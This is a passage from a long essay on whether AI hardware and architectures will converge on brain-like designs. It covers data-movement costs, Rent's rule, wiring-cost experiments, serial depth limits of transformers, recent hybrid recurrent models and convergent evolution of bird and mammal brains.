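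Latent attention also does more arithmetic with each byte it fetches. When every head has its own keys and values, the chip performs about one operation per byte. Sharing them between heads, as Llama does, raises this to 16, and compressing them, as DeepSeek does, raises it to roughly 240. A B200 working with 16-bit numbers can perform about 280 operations in the time it takes to fetch a byte, so latent attention comes close to making full use of both the chip's arithmetic units and its memory bandwidth.

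Limits on data movement have influenced these designs, but a specialist who knows the original transformer will recognize all of them. None makes the transformer more like a brain. A GPU is most efficient when it fetches a large block of weights and uses it many times, whereas a brain never shares its weights with another brain.

### How much traffic the brain avoids

Cannell estimates the energy GPUs would use to move data in a network the size of a brain. The network's weights would fill about 10¹⁵ bits. Reading all of them once over 3 centimeters of wire would use about 3,000 joules, so reading them 100 times a second would take 300 kilowatts. In the brain, the weights stay in the synapses and only the outputs of neurons travel. Each neuron has about 10,000 connections, so the brain moves about 10,000 times less data over such distances.

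The power figure is probably too high for a program that imitated the brain closely. Cannell estimates that a synapse is active only once every two seconds, so such a program would not need most of its weights in most cycles. But GPUs are bad at fetching scattered weights, so they could not easily save power this way.

The ratio of 10,000 applies to a machine that runs a single mind. Cannell calculates that about 1,000 GPUs from 2021 could have held a brain-sized network in memory and run about 1,000 copies of it together. If 1,000 copies share each fetch, the brain's advantage in data movement falls to a factor of about 10. The copies can share fetches only while their weights are identical. If each copy changed its weights as it learned from its own experience, as a person does, it would need its own fetches and the ratio would return to 10,000.

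Cannell expects this difference to decide the market, because a neuromorphic machine could run 1,000 different minds for the price of 1,000 copies of one, and he thinks buyers will prefer the different minds. So far, AI companies have done well by serving the same few models to millions of people, and batching suits that business. Demand for AI systems that each keep learning on the job would strengthen his case.

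### Rent's rule in chips and brains

Storing weights in the connections avoids fetching them from memory, but the connections then must be physical wires. Wires take up space and material, and long ones add delay. If these constraints favor particular layouts, brains and chips should share some of those layouts.

A regularity called Rent's rule is the best-known candidate. In the 1960s an engineer named Rent noticed that the number of wires C leaving a block of a computer circuit grows with the number of elements n inside it as

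C = k nᵖ,

where k is a constant and p is the Rent exponent. With p = 0.75, a block 16 times as large has 8 times as many wires leaving it. If each element connected only to its nearest neighbors, p would be 1/2 on a flat chip and 2/3 in a solid block, because the wires leaving a block would grow with its edge or its surface. A higher exponent means more long-range connections.

Bassett, Greenfield and colleagues looked for the rule in a small benchmark chip circuit, the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, and two maps of the human brain (*Efficient Physical Embedding of Topologically Complex Information Processing Networks*, 2010). They measured its exponent in two ways. For the topological exponent, they ignored where the elements sit and split each network into halves, quarters and so on, cutting as few connections as possible. For the physical exponent, they placed 5,000 boxes at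 random over the layout and counted the connections crossing each box's boundary. They also rewired each network, once at random and once to make the wires as short as possible.

| Network | Elements | Physical exponent | Topological exponent | Topological, random rewiring | Topological, shortest wires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip circuit | 440 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.46 |
| *C. elegans* | 277 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.43 |
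| Human brain, from MRI scans | 104 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.59 |
| Human brain, from fiber tracing | 1,000 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.57 |

All four networks follow the rule, with topological exponents between 0.73 and 0.78. All four also consist of modules, groups of elements with many connections inside and few outside, and these contain smaller modules. In theory, the physical exponent of such a network can't be lower than the topological one, and the two should be equal if the network is well placed. The two exponents are nearly equal in the worm and the fiber map, but they differ more in the chip.

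None of the networks had the shortest possible wiring. In the fiber map, rewiring cut the average length of a connection by more than half, but it also removed most of the long-range connections that let distant parts exchange information. Bassett and colleagues conclude that evolution and chip design both trade extra wire for richer connections. The review *Spatial Embedding Imposes Constraints on the Network Architectures of Neural Systems* (2018) supports this with evidence that models that balance short wires against efficient communication resemble real brain networks more closely than models that only minimize wire.

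Solé and Seoane count Rent's rule among their cases of convergent design, which is fair, since no chip designer set out to copy a worm's exponent. But the likeness is loose. Random rewiring raised the worm's topological exponent only from 0.77 to 0.79, which is within the margin of error, so a network can have nearly the same exponent without any particular design. The data were also limited, since the chip was a single small circuit and the MRI map inferred connections indirectly, from how the volumes of brain regions vary together across 259 people.

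Systems that don't compute also follow Rent's rule. *Embedding of biological distribution networks with differing environmental constraints* (2016) found it in blood vessels and fungal networks, with physical exponents from 0.51 to 0.59, and *Network architecture of energy landscapes in mesoscopic quantum systems* (2018) cites earlier work that found it in the London Underground. The rule is therefore a sign that a network has been fitted efficiently into space. The higher exponents of brains and chips may reflect their need to combine information from distant parts, but from these exponents we could predict only that future hardware will be modular and have many long connections.

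Even the exponent can change with the technology. *Superconducting Optoelectronic Neurons V* (2018) is a design study for artificial neurons that would communicate by light. Its planned network has a topological exponent of about 0.99, well above the brain's, although the estimate is rough because the network has only three levels of modules. If long connections used few resources, designers could choose layouts that have been impractical for both evolution and chip makers.

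### Networks that pay for their connections

Comparisons of existing systems can't show whether wiring costs caused the modules. *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (Clune, Mouret and Lipson, 2013) tested this by evolving small networks in a computer, with and without a cost for connections. Each network received patterns on an artificial retina of eight pixels and had to detect whether both the left and the right half contained an object. In one treatment, a network's chance of reproducing depended only on its accuracy. In the other, it also depended on connection cost, the sum of the squared lengths of all connections. The researchers ran each treatment 50 times for 25,000 generations.

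The researchers measured modularity by comparing the number of connections inside modules with the number expected by chance. The median score was 0.42 with a connection cost and 0.18 without one. The left and right inputs ended up in separate modules in 56 percent of runs with the cost and in none without it. Networks evolved with the cost also did better at the task, with a median accuracy of 100 percent against 98 percent. When the researchers changed the task to deciding whether either half contained an object, these networks adapted in a median of 3 generations, against 65 for the others.

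Clune and colleagues then searched for the best-performing network at every combination of connection cost and modularity. Their results bear on the reply's second premise, that costs leave few efficient designs. They found perfect-scoring networks across the whole range, including some with high connection costs and hardly any modules. Among the low-cost networks, lower cost went with more modularity. Connection cost therefore narrowed the choice of designs only to the extent that the designer had to keep it low.

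The retina task splits into two halves, which favors modules. On a task that required information from all eight pixels, a connection cost still increased modularity, but by less. Another group got a similar result when optimizing the layout of computer chips. In *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy*, Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2015) found that connection costs also lead to modules within modules. In an older experiment, simulated networks that learned during their lifetimes became more modular when they had to keep connections short, but other researchers failed to reproduce this with different learning rules. The effect may therefore depend on how a system learns, and a future designer might use learning rules that nobody has tried.

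Achterberg, Akarca and colleagues (2023), in *Spatially embedded recurrent neural networks reveal widespread links*, moved from evolution to ordinary training. They used recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one step to the next, and gave each unit a fixed position in three-dimensional space. The network saw a goal in one corner of a small grid, remembered it during a delay, and then chose whichever of two options lay closer to it. Training minimized

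task error + γ Σ |wᵢⱼ| dᵢⱼ cᵢⱼ,

where wᵢⱼ is the weight between units i and j, dᵢⱼ is the distance between them, cᵢⱼ measures how easily signals pass between them by all available routes, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. Long connections were expensive, as were connections between units that could already communicate well.

The trained networks had several properties of the primate cortex at once. They formed modules with short paths between them, units with similar functions sat close together, and individual units responded to mixtures of features instead of one each. A single penalty produced all of these properties, which is good evidence that they are linked. But the researchers chose the penalty with the brain in mind, so the experiment can't show what a designer working under different constraints would arrive at.

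Sheeran, Ham and colleagues (2024), in *Spatial embedding promotes a specific form of modularity with low entropy*, tested whether the result depended on the type of unit. They trained 1,000 networks of ordinary units for each penalty on the same choice task, and 100 networks of spiking units, which send pulses as neurons do, to recognize spoken digits. In both cases, the spatial penalty made networks more modular than a penalty on weight size alone, and it concentrated the weight in fewer connections. Sheeran and colleagues infer that many modular layouts are possible but that spatial constraints confine networks to a "much smaller window" of them. This supports the second premise somewhat indirectly, because they measured how unevenly each network spread its weights, not how many layouts would work.

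A network seems to need more than a general penalty on distance to resemble the brain more closely. In *Geometric constraints and cognitive inputs jointly shape emergent brain dynamics and topology*, spatial networks predicted people's measured brain activity only when the units were arranged like the brain's actual regions, and the match also depended on how the task's inputs entered the network. *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases* (2026) likewise replaces an artificial grid with the positions of real neurons. There is no reason to expect a machine with a different shape and different sensors to develop the same map.

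A larger difficulty is that most AI networks exist only in software. Two units on a GPU have no fixed distance between them, and fetching the weight that joins them takes the same effort wherever a diagram would place them. Sparse, local wiring saves material in a brain but can be inefficient on a GPU, which works best on full blocks of numbers. The need to limit data movement therefore favors different architectures on different hardware. The wiring experiments would apply more directly to AI if each connection in the network were a physical part of the machine.

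### Chips that compute where they store

Some chips keep each weight in a fixed place. Cannell regards the crossbar as the most efficient flat layout for an analog chip of this kind. Input wires run in one direction and output wires cross them, with a small device at each crossing whose electrical conductance stores a weight. The current through each device equals the input voltage times the conductance. The currents add up along each output wire, giving the weighted sum that an artificial neuron computes, without moving any weights. Cannell sees a three-dimensional version of this layout in the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps coordinate movement.

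Analog chips of this kind remain mostly experimental. Their devices are noisy, and converting the currents back into digital numbers uses much of the energy they save. Digital chips that keep memory close to arithmetic are further along in development. IBM's NorthPole, presented in 2023, holds all its weights on the chip, and in 2024 IBM ran a language model with 3 billion weights on 16 NorthPole chips. Cerebras makes a processor the size of a dinner plate, with 44 gigabytes of memory spread among its computing cores. Its memory bandwidth is 21 quadrillion bytes a second, more than 2,000 times that of a B200. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a fast coding model that runs on Cerebras hardware.

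Neuromorphic chips with spiking units resemble the brain more closely but are less widely used. Intel's Hala Point, a 2024 research machine, has 1.15 billion artificial neurons and 128 billion synapses, less than a thousandth as many synapses as a human brain. It draws up to 2,600 watts.

The commenter who imagined an in-memory chip running unchanged AI software wrote that calling such a system brain-like would be like comparing a fighter jet to a sparrow because both have wings. IBM and Cerebras have since run transformers on chips that keep memory next to the arithmetic circuits, and the models did not need a new architecture. These results are only a partial test of his objection, but they support it so far.

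Cannell replied that the models that run efficiently on a large in-memory machine are basically the brain-like ones. He explained that by "brain-like" he mostly meant neuromorphic, which made his claim "almost a tautology". The commenter answered that a near-tautology carries little information, and asked how anyone could tell whether a new learning algorithm was neuromorphic.

Cannell's essay gives two examples of hardware changing the way a network learns. Engineers train networks on large batches of examples because this suits GPUs, and he expects a switch to small batches, closer to how brains learn, once the weights stay in place. Convolutional networks apply the same small filter at every point of an image, which is convenient when the chip can fetch the filter once and reuse it, but a brain-like machine would need a separate physical copy at each point. Attention may also fit poorly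 on analog crossbars, because its keys and values change with every new text and many of the devices are slow to rewrite. A full move to such hardware might therefore favor networks with a smaller changing memory.

These links between hardware and architecture are real, but each rules out or discourages only one feature of a design. Cannell thought the region of brain-like designs was wide and that designs would probably converge on it, but when another commenter pressed him, he accepted that "there could be other disjoint regions of high efficiency in architecture space".

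## Parallel and step-by-step computation

Time is the last of the three resources in the reply's first premise, and extra hardware can save only some of it. Adding up 1,024 numbers takes 1,023 additions. A single processor must do them one after another, but 512 processors can add the numbers in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on, finishing in ten rounds. The serial depth of a computation is the number of steps that must follow one another because each needs the result of the last. For this sum it is ten, and more processors would not reduce it.

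Other problems have no such shortcut. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul et al., 2025) illustrates the difference with Sudoku. A solver can fill in many blanks of an easy puzzle independently, but the blanks in a hard puzzle depend on each other, so the solver has to work through a long chain of steps. A stack of easy puzzles may take as much total work as one hard puzzle, but adding more people speeds up only the stack.

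Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the most that extra processors can achieve:

speedup = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s)/N),

where s is the share of the work that must run serially and N is the number of processors. Suppose a program takes 100 seconds on one processor, and 5 of those seconds are serial. With 95 processors the other 95 seconds shrink to 1, so the program takes 6 seconds and runs about 17 times faster. With unlimited processors it would still take 5 seconds. To get below that, an engineer has to make each step faster or find an algorithm with fewer serial steps.

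### How few steps a brain needs

Each step of a brain's computation is slow, so an animal that must react quickly can't use many of them. In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell estimates that each step from one brain area to the next takes about 10 milliseconds, because the receiving neurons must collect a few spikes before they respond. Primates recognize objects and perform other mental tasks in roughly 100 milliseconds to a second, which leaves time for only about ten to a hundred steps. Cannell infers that the brain's learned circuits use close to the fewest sequential steps possible. He examines only vision, but he regards the cortex as a general learning system whose visual areas would learn to process sound if they received it instead. He concludes that "the fastest possible thinking minds will necessarily be brain-like".

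Recognizing an object takes at least one step, so no design could do it more than ten times faster than a brain that takes ten steps, if each step takes the same time. But networks with the same number of steps can have quite different units, wiring and learning rules.

The argument also assumes that a good design uses as few steps as possible. Steps on computer hardware are fast, and engineers have often chosen to use more of them. The 2012 winner of the ImageNet contest, then the main test of image recognition, had 8 sequential layers, and the 2015 winner used networks with up to 152.

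Cannell argues that the brain is slow because of energy limits. Its neurons fire at most about 1,000 times a second, a million times slower than a chip's clock. By his estimate, a machine that did the brain's work a thousand times faster would need about 10 kilowatts, and one that did it a million times faster would need 10 megawatts, enough to make a brain-sized object hotter than the surface of the sun. He therefore argues that a superintelligence could not think much faster than an artificial brain on the same chips, though both might think much faster than a person.

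### Algorithms too deep for a brain

A commenter on Cannell's essay objected that evolution could find only algorithms that run well on slow hardware. Each step in a brain takes 10 milliseconds, so a brain gets about 100 steps a second, whereas a chip gets about a billion. The commenter imagined an image-processing algorithm that needs far fewer operations, but 1,000 of them must run in sequence. A brain would spend 10 seconds on each image. A chip could finish in a millisecond even if every step took 1,000 clock cycles. Evolution would not have found this algorithm, so its absence from brains is no evidence that it doesn't exist.

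The commenter considered two answers. The first is that AI researchers would have found such an algorithm by now, but they took the idea of neural networks from the brain and might not have thought of it otherwise. The second, which the commenter found plausible, is that 1,000 sequential steps don't help much with images. The commenter was less sure that this holds for reasoning and planning, and could imagine a "slightly-alien" version of human thought that sometimes used fast serial operations.

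The commenter's example of computing a sine shows how extra steps can replace memory. A programmer who must produce sin(x) in about 2 clock cycles has to look up the answer in an enormous table. A table covering every 32-bit number would fill about 17 gigabytes. With 10 cycles, there is time to subtract multiples of 2π first, and a much smaller table will do. With 200 cycles the programmer needs no table, because a formula such as

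sin x ≈ x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 − x⁷/5040 + …

gives the answer through a short series of multiplications. A brain, with its huge memory and few steps, is closer to the table.

Cannell replied that counting operations leaves out the energy needed to reach memory. On a flat chip, the typical distance to a stored number grows with the square root of the memory's size, so a memory 100 times larger has connections about 10 times longer. An algorithm that fetches something from a large memory at every step uses most of its energy moving data along wires. Parallel algorithms tend to need more memory, but they can keep it next to the circuits that use it. He added that extra transistors do little to increase serial speed. Engineers can use tens of billions of transistors to make a CPU (an ordinary processor) with a few dozen cores or a GPU with tens of thousands of arithmetic units, and the CPU's clock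 is not much faster than the GPU's.

This is a good reply for algorithms that search a large store of data at every step. For the sine, though, memory access favors the serial method, because the formula uses only a few numbers, which fit right beside the circuits, while the table is too large to fit there. Nobody knows how much of intelligence could run on such compact calculations. The commenter suggested that an AI might combine a big parallel processor with a small, fast serial one. Language models that write short programs and run them on a CPU already work somewhat like this, and the arrangement is easy to recognize.

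Noise also keeps brains from using long chains of steps. According to Nautilus' *Why Is the Human Brain So Efficient*, errors accumulate and grow over successive steps, so a serial computation needs high precision at each one. Digital chips have that precision, while a typical synapse has about 5 bits of precision.

Today's AI systems use little of a chip's serial speed. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* estimates that a matrix multiplication, the main operation in a neural network, must take at least 100 microseconds to use a GPU efficiently. A model with 100 layers and two such multiplications per layer then needs 20 milliseconds per token, or 50 tokens a second. Chips with memory beside the arithmetic circuits have since run large models at more than 1,000 tokens a second. At that rate, a 100-layer model performs about 200,000 matrix multiplications in sequence each second.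 That is 2,000 times as many sequential steps as a brain can perform, but only one for every 5,000 clock cycles. Neural networks therefore don't currently run most of the fast serial algorithms in the commenter's objection.

### Why transformers replaced recurrent networks

Until about 2017, the best language systems were recurrent networks. Such a network reads a text in order and updates its memory h at each position t:

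hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ),

where xₜ is the current token and f is a function with learned weights. Because f is nonlinear, there is no general shortcut to the thousandth memory that skips the 999 before it. Training on a text of 8,000 tokens takes 8,000 updates in sequence, and backpropagation then has to go through them all in reverse. Engineers can train on many texts at once to keep a GPU busy, but they can't shorten the chain.

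Transformers avoid the chain during training by processing all positions in a text together. They can do this because the whole text is available from the start, and a mask keeps each position from using the tokens after it. The number of sequential steps in a training pass therefore depends on the number of layers and hardly at all on the length of the text. Google researchers introduced the design for translation in 2017, and their larger model beat the best earlier systems after three and a half days of training on eight GPUs. AI companies later trained single models on thousands of GPUs. A trained transformer still generates text one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it.

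### What a fixed number of layers can compute

Parallel training limits what a network can compute in a single pass. Computer scientists describe the limit with circuits of threshold units like those of McCulloch and Pitts. A circuit's size is its number of units, and its depth is the length of the longest chain of units from input to output. A problem belongs to the class TC⁰ if circuits of one fixed depth can solve it for inputs of every length, with their size growing no faster than a fixed power of that length. One example is deciding whether most of the bits in a list are 1s, which a single threshold unit can do.

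Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰ if the precision of its numbers grows with the logarithm of the text's length. Real models have fixed precision, which limits them further. Most computer scientists believe that some problems that ordinary programs can solve in reasonable time are outside TC⁰, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, no such transformer can solve every system of linear equations exactly, or always tell whether a given grammar could produce a given string. These problems seem to need chains of steps that lengthen with the input, so any fixed number of layers is eventually too few.

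Merrill and Sabharwal also speculate that every architecture as parallel as the transformer has similar limits. They call this the parallelism tradeoff. If it exists, future designs are more likely to share it than the wiring losses of present chips, because it is mathematical and better manufacturing would not remove it. But designers could still choose either side of the tradeoff, keeping the parallelism or giving some up to ease the limits.

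The theorem also has little bearing on inputs of ordinary size, because it concerns exact answers on sufficiently long texts. A model with 100 layers might handle every case that anyone will ever type. The theorem doesn't apply to a transformer that reads its own output.

Liu and colleagues call a problem parallel if a network of manageable width can solve it with a depth that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the input's size. For an input of a million items, the base-2 logarithm is about 20, so a depth equal to its square would be about 400. They call all other problems inherently serial. Extra width can often make up for missing depth, but the width may have to grow exponentially.

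A simple example is Rule 110, a row of black and white cells that changes step by step. Eight rules set each cell's next color based on its current color and those of its two neighbors. To find a cell's color after a million steps, a program apparently has to work through the steps one by one. Predicting the motion of billiard balls presents the same difficulty, because someone could in theory arrange their collisions to carry out any computation.

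The serial scaling hypothesis is that many important tasks, including reasoning, planning and physical simulation, are of this kind, so progress on them requires more serial computation, not just more parallel computation. Liu and colleagues support it with experiments by other groups. On four sets of mathematics problems, writing one longer chain of reasoning worked better than taking a majority vote over several short ones, even when both used the same number of tokens. A network with 8 layers of 256 units controlled a simulated humanoid robot better than one with 4 layers of 4,096 units, even though the second network had, by a rough count, more than a hundred times as many weights.

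This evidence fits the hypothesis but doesn't establish it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their theory covers the hardest cases of each problem. A parallel method might solve most cases in practice, or come close enough to the answer. One of their examples is grade-school word problems, which typically take two to eight steps. A network with dozens of layers may well be deep enough for these, and longer reasoning may help for other reasons, such as leaving room to check the work.

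### Getting serial depth back

Written reasoning gives a transformer more serial depth without changing its layers. Each token the model writes becomes part of its input, so later steps can build on it. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, has the same 61 layers as DeepSeek-V3. If it writes 10,000 tokens before answering, its computation can pass through up to 610,000 layers in sequence. Liu and colleagues therefore distinguish an architecture from a model, which also includes how people run the architecture. The transformer architecture is shallow, but a transformer model that reasons in writing can in principle solve inherently serial problems.

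In effect, the model has become a recurrent network whose memory is a text. From one step to the next, only the chosen token passes from the top layer back to the bottom, which is about 17 bits of information for a vocabulary of about 129,000 tokens.

Looped models pass on much more, because they run the same block of layers several times and feed its full output back in as input. Huginn, a 2025 research model with 3.5 billion weights, has two layers at the start, four in a loop and two at the end. After 32 loops, a token has passed through 132 layers. Ouro, a family of models released later that year by ByteDance and academic researchers, loops its layers four times. Its developers reported that versions with 1.4 and 2.6 billion weights matched ordinary models several times larger. Each loop processes all positions together, so training stays parallel over the text. A designer can add depth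 by adding loops.

Written reasoning and loops both keep the familiar parts of a transformer, but written reasoning is easier for people to follow. They can read it, although it may not reflect everything the network does. The numbers that circulate in a loop need further analysis before anyone can interpret them. Since a loop is still easy to recognize in a diagram, an AI system could become much harder to understand while its architecture stayed recognizable.

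### The hardware lottery

Transformers owe some of their success to the GPU, which engineers first developed for video games. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) argues that research ideas often win because they suit the available hardware and software, not because they are better. Early computing history shows that this can delay progress, since a good idea looks like a failure on unsuitable machines. Hooker expects the problem to grow as chips become more specialized, because departing from mainstream approaches becomes more expensive.

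*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies this argument to generative AI. Chip makers optimize their products for transformers, which gives researchers more reason to use transformers, so alternatives such as text diffusion may get less attention than they deserve. This process can also speed up research by concentrating effort on methods that work, as it did when neural networks took off on GPUs in 2012.

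The hardware lottery undermines the reply's third premise, that independent searches have found the efficient designs. If all engineers use the same kind of chip, they are searching the same part of the design space. Cannell's claim that physics itself is parallel offers a possible answer. If adding transistors increases parallel speed much more readily than serial speed, engineers would have built highly parallel chips sooner or later even without video games, and networks that train in parallel would have had an advantage on them. This would explain why parallel designs win in general, but not why attention in particular beat other parallel methods.

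### Models of 2025 and 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic publish almost nothing about the architectures of their leading models. Google described its Gemini 2.5 models, released in 2025, as mixture-of-experts transformers. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, have to reveal the architecture so that others can run the models. The table shows how some of these models relate the positions in a text to one another.

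| Model | Developer and release | Layers that relate positions |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI, July 2025 | Attention in every layer |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI, August 2025 | Attention in every layer, but half the layers see only the latest 128 positions |
| Qwen3-Next | Alibaba, September 2025 | Three recurrent layers for each attention layer |
| Granite 4.0 H | IBM, October 2025 | Nine recurrent layers for each attention layer |
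| MiniMax-M2 | MiniMax, October 2025 | Attention in every layer |
| Kimi Linear | Moonshot AI, October 2025 | Three recurrent layers for each attention layer |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | Nvidia, December 2025 | 23 recurrent layers and 6 attention layers |
| Qwen3.5 | Alibaba, February 2026 | Three recurrent layers for each attention layer |

Recurrence has thus returned, in a form that suits parallel chips. The simplest such layer keeps a square table of numbers S and updates it at each position:

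Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ, output = Sₜqₜ,

where q, k and v are the query, key and value, as in attention, and vₜkₜᵀ is the table made by multiplying every number in the value by every number in the key. The updates are additions, so a chip can combine them in pairs, like the 1,024 numbers at the start of this section. The layers in the models above also let old contents fade or overwrite them, but in ways that still allow the work to run in parallel. Older recurrent networks applied a nonlinear function at every step and had no such shortcut.

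The new layers save memory because S stays the same size however long the text is, but they don't necessarily add serial depth. Several of these models use a version of Mamba, a recurrent design from 2023. Liu and colleagues classify both Mamba and the transformer as unable to solve inherently serial problems in a single pass. Developers have therefore brought back the fixed memory of recurrent networks but not their long chains of dependent steps. A fixed memory also loses details, which is one reason these hybrids keep some attention layers.

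Diffusion language models depart further from writing one token at a time. They start with a text whose tokens are all hidden and fill in many of them at once over a series of rounds. LLaDA, a model with 8 billion weights that Chinese researchers released in February 2025, performed about as well as an ordinary model of its size. The company Inception reported speeds above 1,000 tokens a second for its Mercury models on standard GPUs. But LLaDA and Mercury both use a transformer to fill in the hidden tokens. LLaDA's differs from the usual kind mainly in that every position can use the tokens after it as well as those before it.

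Liu and colleagues proved that a diffusion model's rounds add little depth, even though they run one after another. If the model's network is in TC⁰ and its answer has a fixed size, it cannot solve a problem outside TC⁰, even with infinitely many rounds. They point out that an early diffusion language model predicted text about as well with 32 rounds as with 1,024. Their theorem does not cover a model whose answer grows with the problem, so a diffusion model that writes out longer reasoning might avoid this limit.

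### A shared limit or path dependence

All these models are stacks of layers that alternate between relating positions in the text and processing each position separately, and all of them train in parallel over the text. These similarities could reflect a limit that every designer faces, or they could be due to path dependence, where a design persists because of earlier choices, whether or not it is the best available.

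The number of similar models is weak evidence for a limit, because developers copy each other. Kimi K2 closely follows DeepSeek-V3's layout. LLaDA2.0, a late-2025 diffusion model with 100 billion weights, was converted from an ordinary language model. Developers also use the same software libraries and mostly similar chips. Google designs its own chips, but they are also built to multiply large matrices, so they hardly provide an independent test.

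The two explanations are easier to separate if we compare architectures without regard to speed. If a recurrent network learns as well as a transformer from the same data with the same number of weights, and loses only because it takes longer on a GPU, then the hardware is the cause. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI compared transformers with LSTMs, the most popular recurrent networks of the 2010s. With equal numbers of weights, the two were about equally good at predicting the first tokens of a text, but transformers were better at later tokens, where more of the earlier text could help. Attention therefore has an advantage that doesn't come from the GPU, because it keeps the whole text available while an LSTM has to compress it into a fixed-size memory. But the comparison included only one older kind of recurrent network, so it is weak evidence about designs nobody has tried.

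MiniMax released M1, a large model with seven recurrent layers for each attention layer, in June 2025, but returned to attention in every layer for M2, also a large model. The company said that hybrids had looked as good as full attention in small tests but did worse at scale on multi-step reasoning, and that the software for recurrent layers was immature. The reasoning results suggest a real weakness in the design, whereas the software problem is path dependence, which better software can remove. Alibaba and Nvidia continued with hybrids, so the weakness may have been in MiniMax's version.

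The decisive test would be to build a chip that runs a few chains of steps much faster than a GPU, and then to spend as much effort designing networks for it as engineers have spent on transformers. If the best networks still trained in parallel and used attention, the likeness among today's models would seem to come from a shared limit. If nonlinear recurrent networks worked best, it would seem to come from the GPU. IBM and Cerebras have run transformers on their unusual chips, but this doesn't provide the test, because engineers had already developed those architectures on conventional hardware.

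An easier test is to track the share of attention layers in new models as software for the alternatives improves. Mamba came with custom code that kept its memory in the fastest part of a GPU, and within two years several large developers had adopted Mamba or something similar. If attention's share keeps falling as such tools mature, some of its former dominance was path dependence. If the share levels off at one layer in four or one in ten across companies that don't copy each other's ratios, that would suggest a lasting need for exact recall.

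## Independent evolution of nervous systems

Animal lineages that split hundreds of millions of years ago can't copy one another's nervous systems the way engineers copy one another's architectures, so they offer a better test of the reply's third premise, that independent searches have reached the same efficient designs. But two nervous systems may be alike only because both lineages kept what they inherited from a common ancestor.

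### Convergence, homology and parallelism

A trait shared by two species is homologous if both inherited it from a common ancestor, and convergent if the ancestor lacked it and each lineage evolved it separately. The wings of bats and birds are homologous as forelimbs, because their common ancestor had forelimbs, but convergent as wings, because that ancestor couldn't fly. Anyone claiming convergence therefore has to specify the trait.

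Parallelism occurs when separate lineages evolve a similar trait from the same inherited genes and developmental processes. The camera eyes of octopuses and humans are a partial example. Their common ancestor had simple light-sensitive cells at most, and the lens and retina evolved separately in each lineage. An octopus's light sensors face the incoming light, while ours face away from it. But both eyes detect light with opsin proteins, and a gene called Pax6 helps start the development of both. In 1995, Walter Gehring's group switched on the mouse version of this gene in fruit fly larvae, and the flies grew extra fly eyes on their legs and wings.

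These distinctions affect how much we can learn about design from a similarity between species. A homologous trait is the result of one evolutionary search, however many species share it. Parallel traits come from separate searches, but these begin with the same parts and may reach the same result for that reason alone.

Biologists can't always tell whether animals inherited a shared trait from a common ancestor or evolved it separately. In *Revisiting nerve nets*, Jokura and Jékely (2026) discuss whether the common ancestor of worms, insects and vertebrates had a central nerve cord. In one marine worm, the genes that mark out types of nerve cell across the cord follow the same order as in vertebrates, which suggests that both inherited the cord. But many related animals lack this pattern, so some researchers think that nerve cords evolved separately in several lineages from a diffuse net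 of neurons, using the same inherited genes. Jokura and Jékely consider a single origin of the central nervous system possible, partly because central nervous systems share molecular patterns that diffuse ones lack.

### Gould and Conway Morris on replaying evolution

Stephen Jay Gould's *Wonderful Life* (1989) describes the Burgess Shale, a Canadian fossil bed about 508 million years old. Many of its animals looked like nothing alive today. Gould argued that luck had largely decided which lineages survived, so a replay of evolution from that point would produce a different living world, probably without anything like humans.

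Simon Conway Morris, a paleontologist who had described several of these fossils, came to the opposite conclusion. In *Life's Solution* (2003), he collected many examples of convergence, from eyes to farming in some ants, and argued that evolution keeps returning to a few workable solutions. He expected a replay to produce something with human-like intelligence eventually.

The two views conflict less than they seem to. Gould was mostly concerned with which lineages survive, while Conway Morris was concerned with the traits that survivors acquire. If a different group of animals had dominated the oceans, its members might still have evolved camera eyes. Conway Morris's claim matters more for AI, since a design can be recognizable no matter who develops it.

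Evolution can be replayed with bacteria. In 1988 Richard Lenski started 12 identical populations of *E. coli* and began freezing samples at regular intervals. All 12 populations came to grow faster and have larger cells, as Conway Morris would expect. But only one evolved the ability to feed on citrate, which was plentiful in their flasks, and that took about 31,500 generations. Zachary Blount and colleagues restarted this population from its frozen samples. Only samples from generation 20,000 or later evolved the ability again, so an earlier mutation must have made it possible. Searches under the same pressure can therefore find the same easy improvements and still miss a valuable one that depends on an unlikely first step.

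### Bird and mammal forebrains

Solé and Seoane's main example of converging minds is birds and mammals, whose lineages split about 324 million years ago according to *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness*. Crows and parrots have brains of 1 to 25 grams, yet their reasoning is comparable to that of chimpanzees, whose brains weigh about 400 grams. This is partly because birds pack their neurons more tightly. Songbirds and parrots have about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same weight.

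The relevant part of the brain is the pallium, the upper region of the forebrain. In mammals it is mostly cortex, a sheet of neurons in layers, while in birds it is mostly clusters of neurons. For a long time anatomists saw no layers in the bird pallium, but *Conscious birds* describes how researchers used polarized light to trace the direction of nerve fibers and found layers, columns and a repeated small circuit. This arrangement exists only in the areas that process the senses, not in the areas that combine information from different senses, which a crow presumably needs for its most difficult problems.

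The likeness is closer in how the circuits work. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive approach to characterize the circuit between the E and the MVL*, traced connections between two visual areas of the pigeon pallium and found that they run both ways but mostly forward. Visual areas in the mammalian cortex also send signals forward and back. *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness* lists four features that may be necessary for complex thought in birds:

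- many neurons in the areas that combine information;
- a region that works like the mammalian prefrontal cortex, which helps with planning;
- a rich supply of the transmitter dopamine to the combining areas;
- flexible patterns of activity that hold information in working memory.

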